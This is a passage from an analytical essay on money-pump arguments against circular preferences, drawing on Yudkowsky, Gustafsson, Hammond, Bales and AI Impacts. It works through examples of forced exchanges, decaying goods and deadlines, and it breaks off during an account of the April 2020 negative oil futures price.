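In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a numerical example that makes the loss easier to see. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange.

1. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, and has 3 oranges.
2. She trades 1 orange for 2 apples, and has 2 apples and 2 oranges.
3. She trades 1 orange for 3 apples, and has 5 apples and 1 orange.

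Alice paid 4 apples for each orange she bought, then sold one for 2 apples and another for 3, so she lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky argues that no fixed value of an orange in apples can explain all three trades.

Alice's preferences are inconsistent even if the value she places on an orange changes as she trades. That value might reasonably change, because she has no apples after the first trade and may then accept fewer apples for an orange than she gave up for one. Call her first bundle A, the 3 oranges C, and the 2 apples and 2 oranges B. Call her last bundle A−, since it is A with 3 apples missing. If each trade reflects what she prefers, she prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, although she also prefers A to A−. This is the three-step money pump from the first section, with the 3 missing apples as the fee.

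In the example, the pump also needs no one to operate it. Alice could make her trades with three strangers at three different stalls, none of whom knows about the others. She would still lose her apples, even though none of the strangers set out to get them.

But the trades alone do not prove that Alice's preferences are circular. She might have bought oranges because she expected to sell them for 5 apples each, only for the price to fall. In that case she made a bad forecast, and her preferences could still be consistent.

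Alice was not forced to trade either. Yudkowsky measures her loss against the 8 apples and 1 orange she would have had "by not making any trades at all", which is a walk-away plan. Suppose her 8 apples would have rotted by evening and the ones she got in return were fresh. Without trading, she would have ended the day with 1 orange. The same three trades would have left her with 5 good apples and 1 orange, so she would have been better off making them.

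Alice's trades in this second story could still be wasteful, but showing it would take a different comparison. If another stall had offered 6 fresh apples for her 8 old ones, she could have finished with 6 apples and 1 orange, which is one more apple than her actual trades left her. Under Yudkowsky's general definition, a strategy is dominated if some other strategy does strictly better, and that other strategy does not have to be standing still.

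### Robert's hospital budget

Yudkowsky's other main character is Robert, a hospital administrator from an experiment published in 2000. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy named Johnny or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry that he would even consider the question.

Yudkowsky gives Robert $100 million and a long list of options, including these three:

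| Option | Cost | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training nurses in hygiene when inserting central lines | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Robert does not care about money at all. He wants to save as many lives as possible and values all of them equally.

These three options cost $1.11 million together, which Robert can easily afford. He has to choose only because the full list is long enough to use up his budget. Suppose he has spent everything, and has bought the liver but not the dialysis machine. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and left him $900,000. His choices don't fit any single price for a life, because buying the liver implies a price of at least $1 million and passing up the machine implies one of at most about $33,000.

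If Robert saves as many lives as he can, he will behave as if he had set a single price per life. He might, for example, accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more. He doesn't need to have any price in mind, and may find the idea repugnant. Yudkowsky makes an exception for options that exceed the budget. A program that saved 100,000 lives for $200 million would cost only $2,000 per life, but Robert could not pay for it.

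This is the best example of waste without an exploiter. Nobody gains from Robert's mistake, and people die who could have lived. It also shows why refusing to compare things may not help. The hospital has a limited amount of money, and any way of spending it will favor some patients over others, even if everyone refuses to weigh a child's life against hospital equipment, as the angry subjects may have thought they should.

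Robert can appear to stand still by leaving the $100 million unspent, but unspent money saves nobody, and saving people is all he cares about. If he can spend it next year, he still has something of value, though Johnny is very ill and may not live that long. If the budget expires at the end of the year, as some real budgets do, he loses the money by waiting. Yudkowsky's example gives no dates, so we can't tell which situation Robert is in.

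Even with an expiring budget, Robert would not face a forced sequence, because he has one budget to divide and can compare the whole list before he spends anything. He also always prefers saving more people to saving fewer, so his preferences are not circular. He has a consistent goal but has failed to act on it, and would presumably be glad if someone pointed this out.

Yudkowsky comes closer to a cycle when he supposes that Robert values children's lives more than old people's. Robert moves $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children, and elsewhere gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people. If he made the second change twice, he would save 4 old people instead of the original 8, and no additional children. Yudkowsky then switches to Alice and her fruit to make the example less distracting. But Alice has handed over her apples, while Robert can correct his plan until he spends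 the money.

### Looking for a forced cycle

The cases of Robert and Alice show that inconsistent choices can be wasteful without an exploiter. The taxi rides are weaker evidence, because the traveler may enjoy them. None of these three people is forced through a sequence of exchanges. The people on Stephen's mountain pass cannot stand still, but they have no circular preferences. Only the commuter at the edge of the lawn has circular preferences and cannot stand still, and only because of the added assumption that they must get to the other side every day.

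Actual cases are hard to find. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online forum thread, began after its poster had looked for one on and off for months. The poster had considered bank overdraft fees, Weight Watchers and the exploitation of addiction, but these looked more like swindles or personal failings than circular trades. Other people suggested casinos, but someone replied that gamblers are paying for excitement. Penny auctions were also suggested, but their customers seem to catch on and leave.

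Two of the suggestions involve pressure from a deadline. In one, people on a monthly salary take out a high-interest loan before every payday, sometimes for decades, because they need to eat before the money arrives. But the person who raised this example thought the borrowers could escape by spending a little less for a few months.

The other is an acquaintance of one contributor. He would buy a new game console, realize he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do much the same again. The story is secondhand, and others in the thread attributed his behavior to bad budgeting or extreme impatience. It includes a forced exchange, because once the rent was due he had to give up either the console or, eventually, his home. But nothing forced him to buy the next console, and he could have broken the cycle by keeping his money.

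## The view that it does not matter how often forced sequences occur

Someone can accept that forced cycles are hard to find and still hold that circular preferences are irrational. On this view, a money pump is meant to refute a set of preferences, not to predict losses. A single counterexample refutes a mathematical rule in the same way, however rarely that case comes up. Writers on AI usually need more than a refutation, because they want to know how machines will behave.

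### No luck in being rational

Gustafsson calls the idea the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, preferences that would force an agent to do something irrational in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, including those where they do no harm. In a money pump, the irrational act is knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free by turning down every offer.

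Gustafsson argues that being rational should not depend on luck. Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences about contracts, but only one of them works for a greedy dean. That professor loses $60, and the other loses nothing. It would be odd to call only the one who loses money irrational, since the two differ only in their employers. Gustafsson concludes that the chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant. He says that he does not assume such situations are likely, and that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects.

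The situation must still be possible, which Gustafsson admits is a substantial assumption. The example of Maurice, who chooses between Rome, mountaineering and staying at home, shows why. Suppose he prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson replies that what Maurice may reasonably care about is whether staying at home is cowardly, and that a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice is possible.

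Covering every possible situation also exposes the argument to counterexamples, because a critic needs only one situation in which plainly sensible preferences lead to exploitation. The usual example is an endless series of offers. An agent that prefers more money to less holds A, and someone offers to add a dollar, then another, and so on forever. The agent can stop at any point and keep the added dollars, but if it never stops, it must return them all and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, yet an agent that accepts them all ends with A−.

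Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require this. If rationality required the agent to accept every later offer, accepting the first would lead to A−, so the agent should refuse the first offer and keep A. He grants that the agent will pass up a sure gain whatever it does, so he treats only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality. Bales, who wants to predict what machines will do, considers only finite series.

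The principle is most plausible if rationality is an ideal that does not depend on circumstances. Someone who thinks being rational means coping well with the situations one is likely to meet has no reason to accept the principle, and for that person it matters how often forced sequences occur.

### The same thing at two prices

David Lewis's remark about refusing to deal with crafty bookmakers comes from *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 2010), which began as a course handout in 1972. In the passage Levy quotes, Lewis grants that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can turn away any who appear. He thinks neither fact matters, because someone open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Lewis says this is irrational whether or not it is risky, and that a Dutch book was never meant as a warning about bookmakers.

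Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that fits Lewis's diagnosis well. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The dealer charges an ordinary price and exploits nobody, but the man values the same radio at the same price differently depending on how the choice comes up.

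A contradiction of this kind can have a size even if no bookmaker exists. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) builds on Lewis's argument to work out how much a bettor could extract from a forecasting program whose predictions don't fit together. The largest sure loss, as a share of the program's starting wealth, is

D / (1 + D),

where D is the gap between what the program predicts now and what, on average, it expects to predict after learning more. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday, but the forecasts it expects to make on Friday average 45%. D is then 0.25, and a bettor could take up to a fifth of its wealth for certain. The formula assumes a particular betting protocol with limited liability. It measures inconsistency and not error, since either forecast might turn out to be accurate. Nor does it estimate how often a bettor will turn up.

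Lewis's diagnosis is harder to apply to circular preferences. The man in the showroom has put two different values on the same purchase, which is a contradiction on any view. But an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has made only one judgment about each pair. Its preference for C over A contradicts the other two only if preferring A to B and B to C commits it to preferring A to C, and that commitment is what the money-pump argument is supposed to prove.

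Levy points out a similar gap in the one-choice version of the argument. Whatever an agent thinks about each pair, it might pick at random from all three options, or treat the choice among them as a new question.

### A rule for every decision tree

The economist Peter Hammond bases his argument on decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices an agent may face in order, with an outcome at the end of each branch. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, requires a decision rule to cover every logically possible finite tree. A narrower rule would fail on some problems that might conceivably arise, and he thinks a complete theory should handle a problem even if it is "entirely hypothetical". His argument does not depend on a contradiction between prices, a fee or an exploiter.

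He adds two requirements. First, the rule's recommendation at any point must depend only on the part of the tree still ahead. Second, if two trees make the same outcomes available, the rule must lead to the same outcomes in both, however the branches are arranged. The rule may permit several options but must always permit at least one.

Cyclic preferences cannot meet these requirements. Suppose a rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when only two of them are available. Consider three trees that each make all three outcomes available.

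1. The agent can take B, or go on to a choice between A and C. If it goes on, it picks C, so it never ends with A.
2. The agent can take C, or go on to a choice between A and B. If it goes on, it picks A, so it never ends with B.
3. The agent can take A, or go on to a choice between B and C. If it goes on, it picks B, so it never ends with C.

Since the same outcomes are available in every tree, the rule must lead to the same result in each. The first tree excludes A, the second B and the third C, so the rule can permit no outcome.

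The proof depends on all three trees. If the third never arose, the agent could choose C whenever all three outcomes were available and keep its circular choices between pairs, without breaking any of the requirements. Hammond can insist on the third tree because his rule has to cover hypothetical problems. Anyone making a prediction about a particular machine would need some reason to think it will face all three trees.

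Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that "abstention from a decision cannot exist", and makes it true by listing abstention among the options whenever the agent can abstain. Waiting is therefore one more branch, which ends with whatever follows from waiting, whether the agent's holding survives or spoils.

Thornley's rule breaks the requirement to look only ahead, because the rule depends on what the agent has already turned down. Hammond thinks an earlier resolution has no force by itself. If keeping it matters, he says, the description of the outcome should include whether the agent kept it. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with letting past refusals guide later choices can reject the proof by rejecting this requirement, however many trees the proof covers.

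A theory that tells people what they ought to do can reasonably be expected to cover every decision tree, since nobody knows which problems they will face. But it is extreme to describe a real agent as covering every tree. Hammond himself compares the complexity of ethical choice to that of chess, in which a best strategy exists but nobody could conceivably find it.

### Bales on hypothetical exploitation

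Bales argues that an advanced AI system gains nothing from being impossible to exploit if the exploitation is purely hypothetical. For the system to actually lose something, others would probably have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to do so. For example, if the preferences concern a rare mineral, the exploiter would need access to some of it.

Consistent preferences would not protect the system from people who want to exploit it. Fraudsters lie to their victims, well-informed investors profit from ignorant ones, and powerful countries threaten weak ones. None of these methods requires the victim to have circular preferences, so an exploiter whose money pump fails can try one of them instead.

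Bales also thinks immunity is expensive:

- Effort spent on making a system's preferences consistent could have gone into something more useful, such as making it better at reasoning about financial markets.
- Maximizing expected utility exactly, over a detailed description of the world, takes more computation than any real system can do. Approximations are possible, but they have costs too.
- A system with circular preferences that helps to train its successor may not want to fix them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the successor prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to get A rather than C, which from the first system's point of view is paying to make things worse.

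The last of these depends on the first system caring about what happens whoever brings it about, as Bales notes.

His evidence from existing institutions is the three-person company board mentioned in the first section. The votes he describes imply these rankings:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

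Each director's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. If the company owned X, a supplier could in principle sell it Z, then Y, then X again, collecting a fee each time, and the directors would approve each exchange two to one.

Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the weakness does little harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

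He calls these arguments "handwavey", which is fair. The example shows that majority voting can produce a cycle, but not that real boards often have one. If cycles are rare, boards could survive with majority voting even if every cycle were ruinous. Still, the example counts against the assumption that competition will remove every weakness a philosopher can describe, because this weakness has long been well known and boards have kept majority voting.

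In a footnote, Bales concedes that an agent might come to harm without an exploiter, because its preferences and outside events could together lead it through a bad series of choices. He thinks this supports immunity only in the cases likely to arise naturally. Full immunity would make more sense against an adversary, who could look for any weakness and target it.

This concession is the part of Bales's argument where forced sequences matter most. If leases, deadlines and spoiling goods often push agents around cycles, the limited immunity he describes would have to cover many cases. His conclusion allows for this, since he expects AI systems to face pressure to become less exploitable, especially in the cases they are likely to encounter, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

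### What it would take for losses to change a system

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is more sympathetic to the idea that inconsistency creates pressure for change. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. The program agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original $5 membership.

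If the program only wants a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards, though an observer could always suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace describes three ways this waste could lead to change. The program could reform itself, the people or processes that produce it could make it more consistent, or more consistent programs could outcompete it.

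AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists roughly what would have to be true for a system to reform itself:

1. It can detect the inconsistency.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
3. The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, because each exchange was worth making.
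4. It is able to change its own preferences.

Similar conditions apply to an outsider with power over the system, such as its developer.

How often forced sequences occur matters mainly for the second condition. A cycle that costs $60 and comes up once in 10,000 days costs an average of 0.6 cents a day, so fixing it is unlikely to be a priority, whereas the same cycle every day would cost $60 a day. But even frequent losses do not guarantee change, because a system that cannot detect the cycle or alter its preferences will keep losing money. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and Grace observes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

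Training may get around some of these conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. If going around a cycle lowers the score, training can discourage it even if neither the system nor its developers ever identify the cycle. But training can only correct what happens during training, so it would have nothing to correct if a forced sequence were common in the world but absent from training. Bales suggests that a system may behave like an expected-utility maximizer mostly in settings that resemble the ones it was trained in.

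Later writing has tended to support Bales. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) endorses his claim that maximizing expected utility can have large drawbacks and limited benefits, and adds that a system with limited computing power may do better without it. It also questions whether consistency is rationally required at all, and so disagrees with Gustafsson.

The forum post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* makes a related complaint about the argument from exploitability. It recommends asking directly which kinds of agent are easier to train and more competitive to deploy. In one of its examples, the developers of a trading system see its profits and losses every day but may wait far longer for a court to rule on whether a trade was legal. Daily profit figures would probably expose a trading system that kept paying to return to the position it started from.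 Such feedback would help much less in detecting losses that are small, slow to appear or hard to quantify.

### Whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and whether they will last

Evidence about how often forced sequences occur cannot settle whether cyclic preferences are irrational. If Gustafsson is right about luck and his Upfront Money Pump works, such preferences are irrational even if no agent ever faces a money pump. If he is wrong, finding many real forced cycles would not make his argument sound, because an agent that is forced into a loss may just have been unlucky.

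The same evidence is highly relevant to whether a real system will keep such preferences. Whatever philosophers conclude about its rationality, a system that loses reward to a forced cycle every week of its training is under pressure to change, while a system that never faces such a cycle could keep its circular preferences for as long as it runs.

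## When being unable to stand still recreates a money pump

An agent that has to give up what it holds can't be money-pumped in the strict sense, because it could never have kept it for free. It can still trade around a cycle and waste money, but only if several other conditions hold.

### Walking away

The main assumption behind Gustafsson's money pumps is what he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Under this principle, an agent should never follow a plan that ends in X− when all of the following hold:

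1. X− is a soured version of X, which means that it is certainly worse in some way the agent cares about and otherwise the same.
2. The agent prefers X to X−.
3. Another plan available to the agent ends in X, and it is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers.
4. The agent knows what decision problem it faces.

Under the first two conditions, the loss can be of anything the agent cares about, such as time or comfort. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in giving money away if one doesn't prefer to have more of it.

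The third condition requires a walk-away plan. The professor in the dean's office could refuse every swap and leave with contract A. X is whatever the agent ends up with by walking away, which may differ from what it started with. If someone turns down all of a baker's offers and their fresh loaf is stale by the end of the week, X is the stale loaf. The principle forbids ending the week with a stale loaf and less money, but not paying for a fresh one. A tenant who has to move out and take one of two other rooms has no walk-away plan, so the principle does not apply.

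Gustafsson writes that it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but not necessarily irrational to pay for something you can no longer have for free. He is describing an agent that, late in a money pump, has already given up its chance to keep A, the item it started with. The same reasoning applies to an agent that never had such a chance.

The fourth condition excludes surprises. Gustafsson mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Briggs that the exploiter need only behave as the agent expects, whatever else the exploiter knows. On either version of the condition, a loss caused by an unannounced deadline is not evidence against the agent's preferences.

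In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty points out that foresight, too, protects an agent from the standard pump only if the agent can decline a trade and keep what it has. His example is Jones, who has circular preferences among ice cream flavors and knows exactly which swaps a seller called Mr Whippee will offer. Refusing the first swap helps her only if she then keeps her pint of vanilla and all her money.

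### A looser test

One could drop the walk-away plan and ask only whether the agent paid for something it could have had by another route without the fee. The philosopher John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump shows how this looser test differs from Gustafsson's principle.

The agent prefers A− to B, B− to C, and C− to A. It first picks one of three menus and then chooses between the two options on it.

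| Menu | Options | The agent takes | Where it could have avoided the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− or B | A− | A is on the third menu |
| Second | B− or C | B− | B is on the first menu |
| Third | C− or A | C− | C is on the second menu |

Whichever menu the agent picks, it pays a fee for something that was free on another menu.

Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation. An exploiter can't rely on the agent to pick a particular menu. If the agent starts with A, the exploiter may have to hand over B or C to collect the fee. The agent may also gain, since it prefers C− to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that it isn't clear that anyone profits at the agent's expense.

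Gustafsson considers a looser test for a money pump, on which it is enough that the agent took X− when it could have had X. This test would make money pumps much easier to construct, but he rejects it because, in the endless series of offers described in the previous section, an agent that merely prefers more money to less would fail it whatever it did. He also thinks that giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a different way from choosing a worse sequence than one could have.

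The objection about endless offers applies only when there is no last offer. In a finite problem, an agent with a consistent ranking can work backward from the end and reach the best outcome open to it, so it can always pass the looser test by planning ahead. An agent dealing with leases, perishable goods or annual budgets faces a finite number of decisions, so the looser test is reasonable in those cases. But failing the test is weaker evidence of inconsistent preferences than being exploited is, because an agent with consistent preferences may fail it by planning badly.

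An agent can also fail the looser test by refusing to swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an example from a 2001 paper by Rabinowicz. The agent holds A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A plus some money. Refusing any swap ends the series. The agent prefers A+ to A, A to B, B to C, and C to A+.

The agent would keep C at the last swap. Knowing this, it would keep B at the second swap, and so it keeps A at the first. It has lost nothing it had, and nobody has exploited it, but three swaps would have brought it A and the extra money.

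### Flowers that wilt

An agent whose goods decay can still stand still, but it loses value by doing so. Suppose a host is giving a dinner in three days and already has a bunch of roses (A) for the table. The host prefers roses to tulips (B), tulips to lilies (C), and lilies to roses, and each of these preferences is worth more than $1 to them. Once a day, a florist will swap the host's bunch for a fresh bunch of a different kind for $1. A bunch loses *d* dollars of value each day the host keeps it. The host cares only about the flowers on the table at the dinner and the total spent.

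A host who considers each swap on its own takes lilies on the first day, tulips on the second and roses on the third. This host spends $3 and ends up with fresh roses. A host who refuses every swap spends nothing but ends up with roses worth 3*d* less than fresh ones. Cycling therefore leaves the host $3 − 3*d* worse off than refusing.

| Loss of value per day | Fees for cycling | Loss from refusing | Difference |
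|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $0.40 | $3.00 | $1.20 | Cycling costs $1.80 more |
| $1.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | None |
| $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 | Cycling leaves the host $1.50 better off |

If *d* is zero, this is an ordinary money pump and the host loses the full $3. The loss shrinks as *d* rises, and it disappears when a day's decay costs as much as a swap.

Strictly speaking, the host does not violate the Principle of Unexploitability even when *d* is $0.40. Fresh roses and $3 less are not a soured version of wilting roses, because they are better in one respect and worse in another. The two can be compared in the table only because the host puts a price on freshness.

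When goods decay, competition among exploiters can also make cycling cheaper than refusing to trade. Gustafsson discusses Etchart's suggestion that exploiters in a competitive market would drive down one another's prices, and replies that their victims would still lose money. That is right if the victims' goods keep their value. But if roses lose $0.40 a day and competition among florists lowers the price of a swap to $0.30, three daily swaps cost $0.90, while refusing them costs $1.20 in lost value.

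The host's circular preferences can waste money even when the flowers wilt fast. Suppose the florist will also replace old roses with fresh roses for $1. The host could then wait until the third day, replace the roses once, and have the same flowers the cycle would have given them for $1. Cycling therefore wastes $2, however fast the flowers wilt. The host misses the cheaper option because on the first day they would rather have lilies than roses. Whether the cycle was wasteful thus depends on what else the florist was selling, even though the speed of wilting determines whether the host should have refused every swap.

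Refusing looks better again over a longer period, because the flowers can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose the roses are worth $9 and lose $1.50 a day, so they are worthless after six days. If the dinner is in six days, cycling costs $6 and refusing costs $9. At nine days both cost $9, and at twelve days cycling costs $12 while refusing still costs $9. Once the roses are worthless, the host can stand still at no further cost, so the pressure to trade depends on both how much value the roses have left and how quickly they lose it.

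### Moves that an agent has to make

In a second invented example, there are three goods, A, B and C. In every period, the agent must give up the good it has and take one of the other two, so it has no walk-away plan at any price. It starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than $1. It cares only about which good it has at the end and how much it has paid. Suppose first that it treats each choice as its last.

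1. Holding A, it can take B or C, and it takes B.
2. Holding B, it can take A or C, and it takes C.
3. Holding C, it can take A or B, and it takes A.

Each move takes the agent to something it likes less than what it had. In the standard pump the agent goes the other way, from A to C to B, and likes each new good better than the last. The direction is different here because the agent can't keep what it has and must choose between two replacements. At the first step it would have been willing to swap A for C, but B was also available and it prefers B to C.

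A second agent, which ranks A first, B second and C third, starts with A and alternates between B and A. After six periods both agents hold A. If every move costs $1, each has paid $6, so the first agent's circular preferences have cost it nothing extra.

Now suppose moves between A and B cost $0.20, while moves into or out of C still cost $1. The first agent pays $0.20, $1 and $1 for each trip around the cycle, or $4.40 for two trips. The second agent makes six moves at $0.20 each and pays $1.20. The first agent could have made the same moves as the second and finished with the same good and $3.20 more.

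This closely resembles a money pump. Ending up with A and $4.40 gone is worse than ending up with A and $1.20 gone, and the agent could have reached either outcome. In a standard money pump, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Here it had no free way to keep A, so its mistake is paying more for A than it had to.

The result depends on which moves are expensive. If moves between A and B cost $1 and moves into or out of C cost $0.20, an agent with consistent preferences can come out worst:

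| Cost of moves | Circular preferences | Ranks A, B, C and takes each choice as its last | Ranks A, B, C and plans ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 for every move | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $0.20 between A and B, $1 into or out of C | $4.40 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| $1 between A and B, $0.20 into or out of C | $2.80 | $6.00 | $1.20 |

In the last row, the shortsighted agent with the consistent ranking keeps paying $1 to move to B because it likes B better than C. It could have gone to C and back each time and finished with A for a fifth of the price. So paying a lot over a forced sequence does not show that an agent's preferences are circular.

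Planning ahead corrects this mistake for the agent with the consistent ranking, but it does nothing for the agent with circular preferences. In the final period, that agent would go from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. One period earlier, if it holds A, it knows that taking B will lead to C and that taking C will lead to A. It prefers C to A, so it takes B, just as it would have done without looking ahead. The same happens if it holds B or C, and in every earlier period. (In the table's second row, this requires each preference to be worth more than $1.60, because the agent could save that much by leaving the cycle once.)

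An agent with foresight can escape the standard money pump by stopping at C. Here the agent can foresee the outcome just as clearly, but it has no option to stop.

### One deadline, two deadlines, three

A single deadline forces only one exchange. Someone with a ticket for a concert on Saturday must use it, sell it or lose it, but can then keep whatever they got in return. To complete a three-good cycle, they would have to make the other two exchanges voluntarily, and they couldn't buy back a seat at that concert after Saturday.

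One or two deadlines do little to make the standard pump work against an agent that plans ahead. Without deadlines, such an agent swaps A for C, refuses B, and keeps C. Suppose instead that C expires at the second decision and the agent would have to take B. It would then pay for A−, which it prefers to B. An agent that knows about the deadline foresees this, so it refuses C at the start and keeps A, losing nothing.

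An agent that learns about the deadline only after accepting C ends up with A−. But it did not know what decision problem it faced, so the Principle of Unexploitability does not apply to it.

Now suppose that A expires as well. The agent has to take C at the first decision and B at the second. At the third, it can keep B or pay for A−, and it pays. It has gone around the whole cycle and paid a fee, but it has wasted nothing, because it had no better option. Because A expired, the agent could not have kept it, and the only other possible ending was B, which it likes less than A−.

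Deadlines also limit how much an exploiter can take. Mr Whippee plans to repeat his series of swaps, and with enough repetitions he could take all of Jones's money. But if he can sell only one swap a day for $1 and has to leave town after nine days, he can take at most $9.

Even Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses, cannot complete the cycle if there is time for only two offers. The agent swaps A for C and C for B, and keeps B. It likes B less than A but has not paid to get A back. The Upfront Money Pump also fails if there is no time for the third offer, even though it requires the agent to accept only one trade. Without the prospect of C, the agent would refuse B to keep A, so it would have no reason to pay for A−.

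A later deadline can help an exploiter whose victim plans ahead. Both of these pumps work because the agent reasons backward from a known last offer, which a deadline provides. Gustafsson notes that it is unclear how such reasoning could begin in a series that never ends.

### What has to be true for a forced cycle to be wasteful

For forced exchanges to recreate something like a money pump without an exploiter, four conditions have to hold together.

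1. **The agent cannot stand still at successive steps.** A cycle of three goods takes at least three exchanges, and each one that the agent could refuse at no cost gives it a chance to stop.
2. **The menus follow the agent's cycle.** At each step, the good that comes next in the cycle must be available, including the one the agent started with.
3. **A cheaper route leads to the same result, and the agent's preferences reject it.** Otherwise the agent may pay a great deal without wasting anything.
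4. **No plan or memory stops the agent.** It must keep choosing the expensive route even after it has had a chance to learn what that route costs.

The first condition can be met to varying degrees. The host with the roses could refuse every swap, but would lose *d* dollars a day by doing so. The closer *d* is to zero, the more the case resembles the dean's office, where refusing was free.

An exploiter can arrange the menus to fit the agent's preferences. Without an exploiter, the menus fit only by chance or because of some regular feature of the agent's surroundings. In the forced-move example, the agent goes around the cycle because both of the other goods are always available. If C were out of stock, the agent would have to go back and forth between A and B, just like the agent with consistent preferences. If only one replacement were available each time, the agent's preferences would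 not affect which good it moved to.

The third condition is easy to overlook because a cycle with a fee at every step looks wasteful. But if every move costs $1, any agent that has to make six moves pays $6, whether or not its preferences are circular. To identify waste, an observer needs to know what the other routes would have cost, so a record of the agent's holdings and payments is not enough.

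An agent that can't keep what it has can't protect itself by maintaining the status quo. Thornley's rule, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, also works badly here. At the first step, the agent takes B and turns down C. At the second, the rule excludes A, because this agent considers A worse than C, so the agent must pay $1 for C. At the third, the rule excludes both A and B, so the agent has no options left.

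The agent would do better to plan at the start to alternate between A and B, since it would then pay $1.20 instead of $4.40. But to stick to this plan, it would have to return to A whenever it held B, even though it would prefer C at that moment.

Memory could also help, if the agent uses it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes decision-tree separability to mean that agents have no memory, but an agent can remember everything it has done and still consider only the options that remain. An agent that tracked its spending could notice that one trip around the cycle had cost $2.20, while going from A to B and back cost $0.40.

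Gustafsson mentions an empirical finding that people do not let themselves be money-pumped continuously, so they do seem to learn. This suggests that a person in a forced cycle might pay for one or two unnecessary trips and then change course, keeping the losses small.

Whether a plan or habit can stop the losses also depends on whether one choice influences the next. Dougherty brings this out with his own money pump, in which Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. Mr Whippee will offer three swaps, whatever she does:

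1. strawberry for vanilla and a small fee;
2. chocolate for strawberry;
3. vanilla for chocolate.

If Jones accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavor, as before, and less money. Yet whatever she does about the other two swaps, accepting the first gives her an extra pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and the fee, and she prefers that. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third swaps. She therefore accepts all three without having to predict her own later choices. (Dougherty assumes that her preference between two flavors doesn't depend on how many pints of each she has.)

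The argument fails if her choices affect one another. Suppose accepting the first swap would lead her to accept the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse the rest. She would end up with her three pints either way, but accepting would cost her the fee, so she should refuse.

Jones can protect herself with a habit of refusing exchanges because she can keep her ice cream. An agent that has to move every period would need a habit of moving cheaply, such as always going back from B to A. Over six periods, that habit would save it $3.20.

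## Decaying holdings, deadlines and required allocations in markets and institutions

Forced exchanges are common in markets and government. Futures contracts expire, budgets lapse, and some trading programs have to accept any order that fits a formula. These exchanges can cause very large losses, but agents with perfectly consistent preferences would suffer them too.

### Oil futures on April 20, 2020

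A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The main US crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, and a contract expires every month. Many buyers have no use for the oil and nowhere to store it, so they plan to sell the contract before it expires.

In April 2020 that became difficult. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, the tanks at Cushing were about 76% full, and press reports suggested that customers had already booked most of the remaining space. According to the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, the May contract opened on April 20 at $17.73 a barrel, fell below zero at 2:08 p.m., and settled at −$37.63. This was the first time the price had been negative in the contract's 37-year history. At the settlement price, a trader holding a single contract had to pay someone $37,630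 to take it over.

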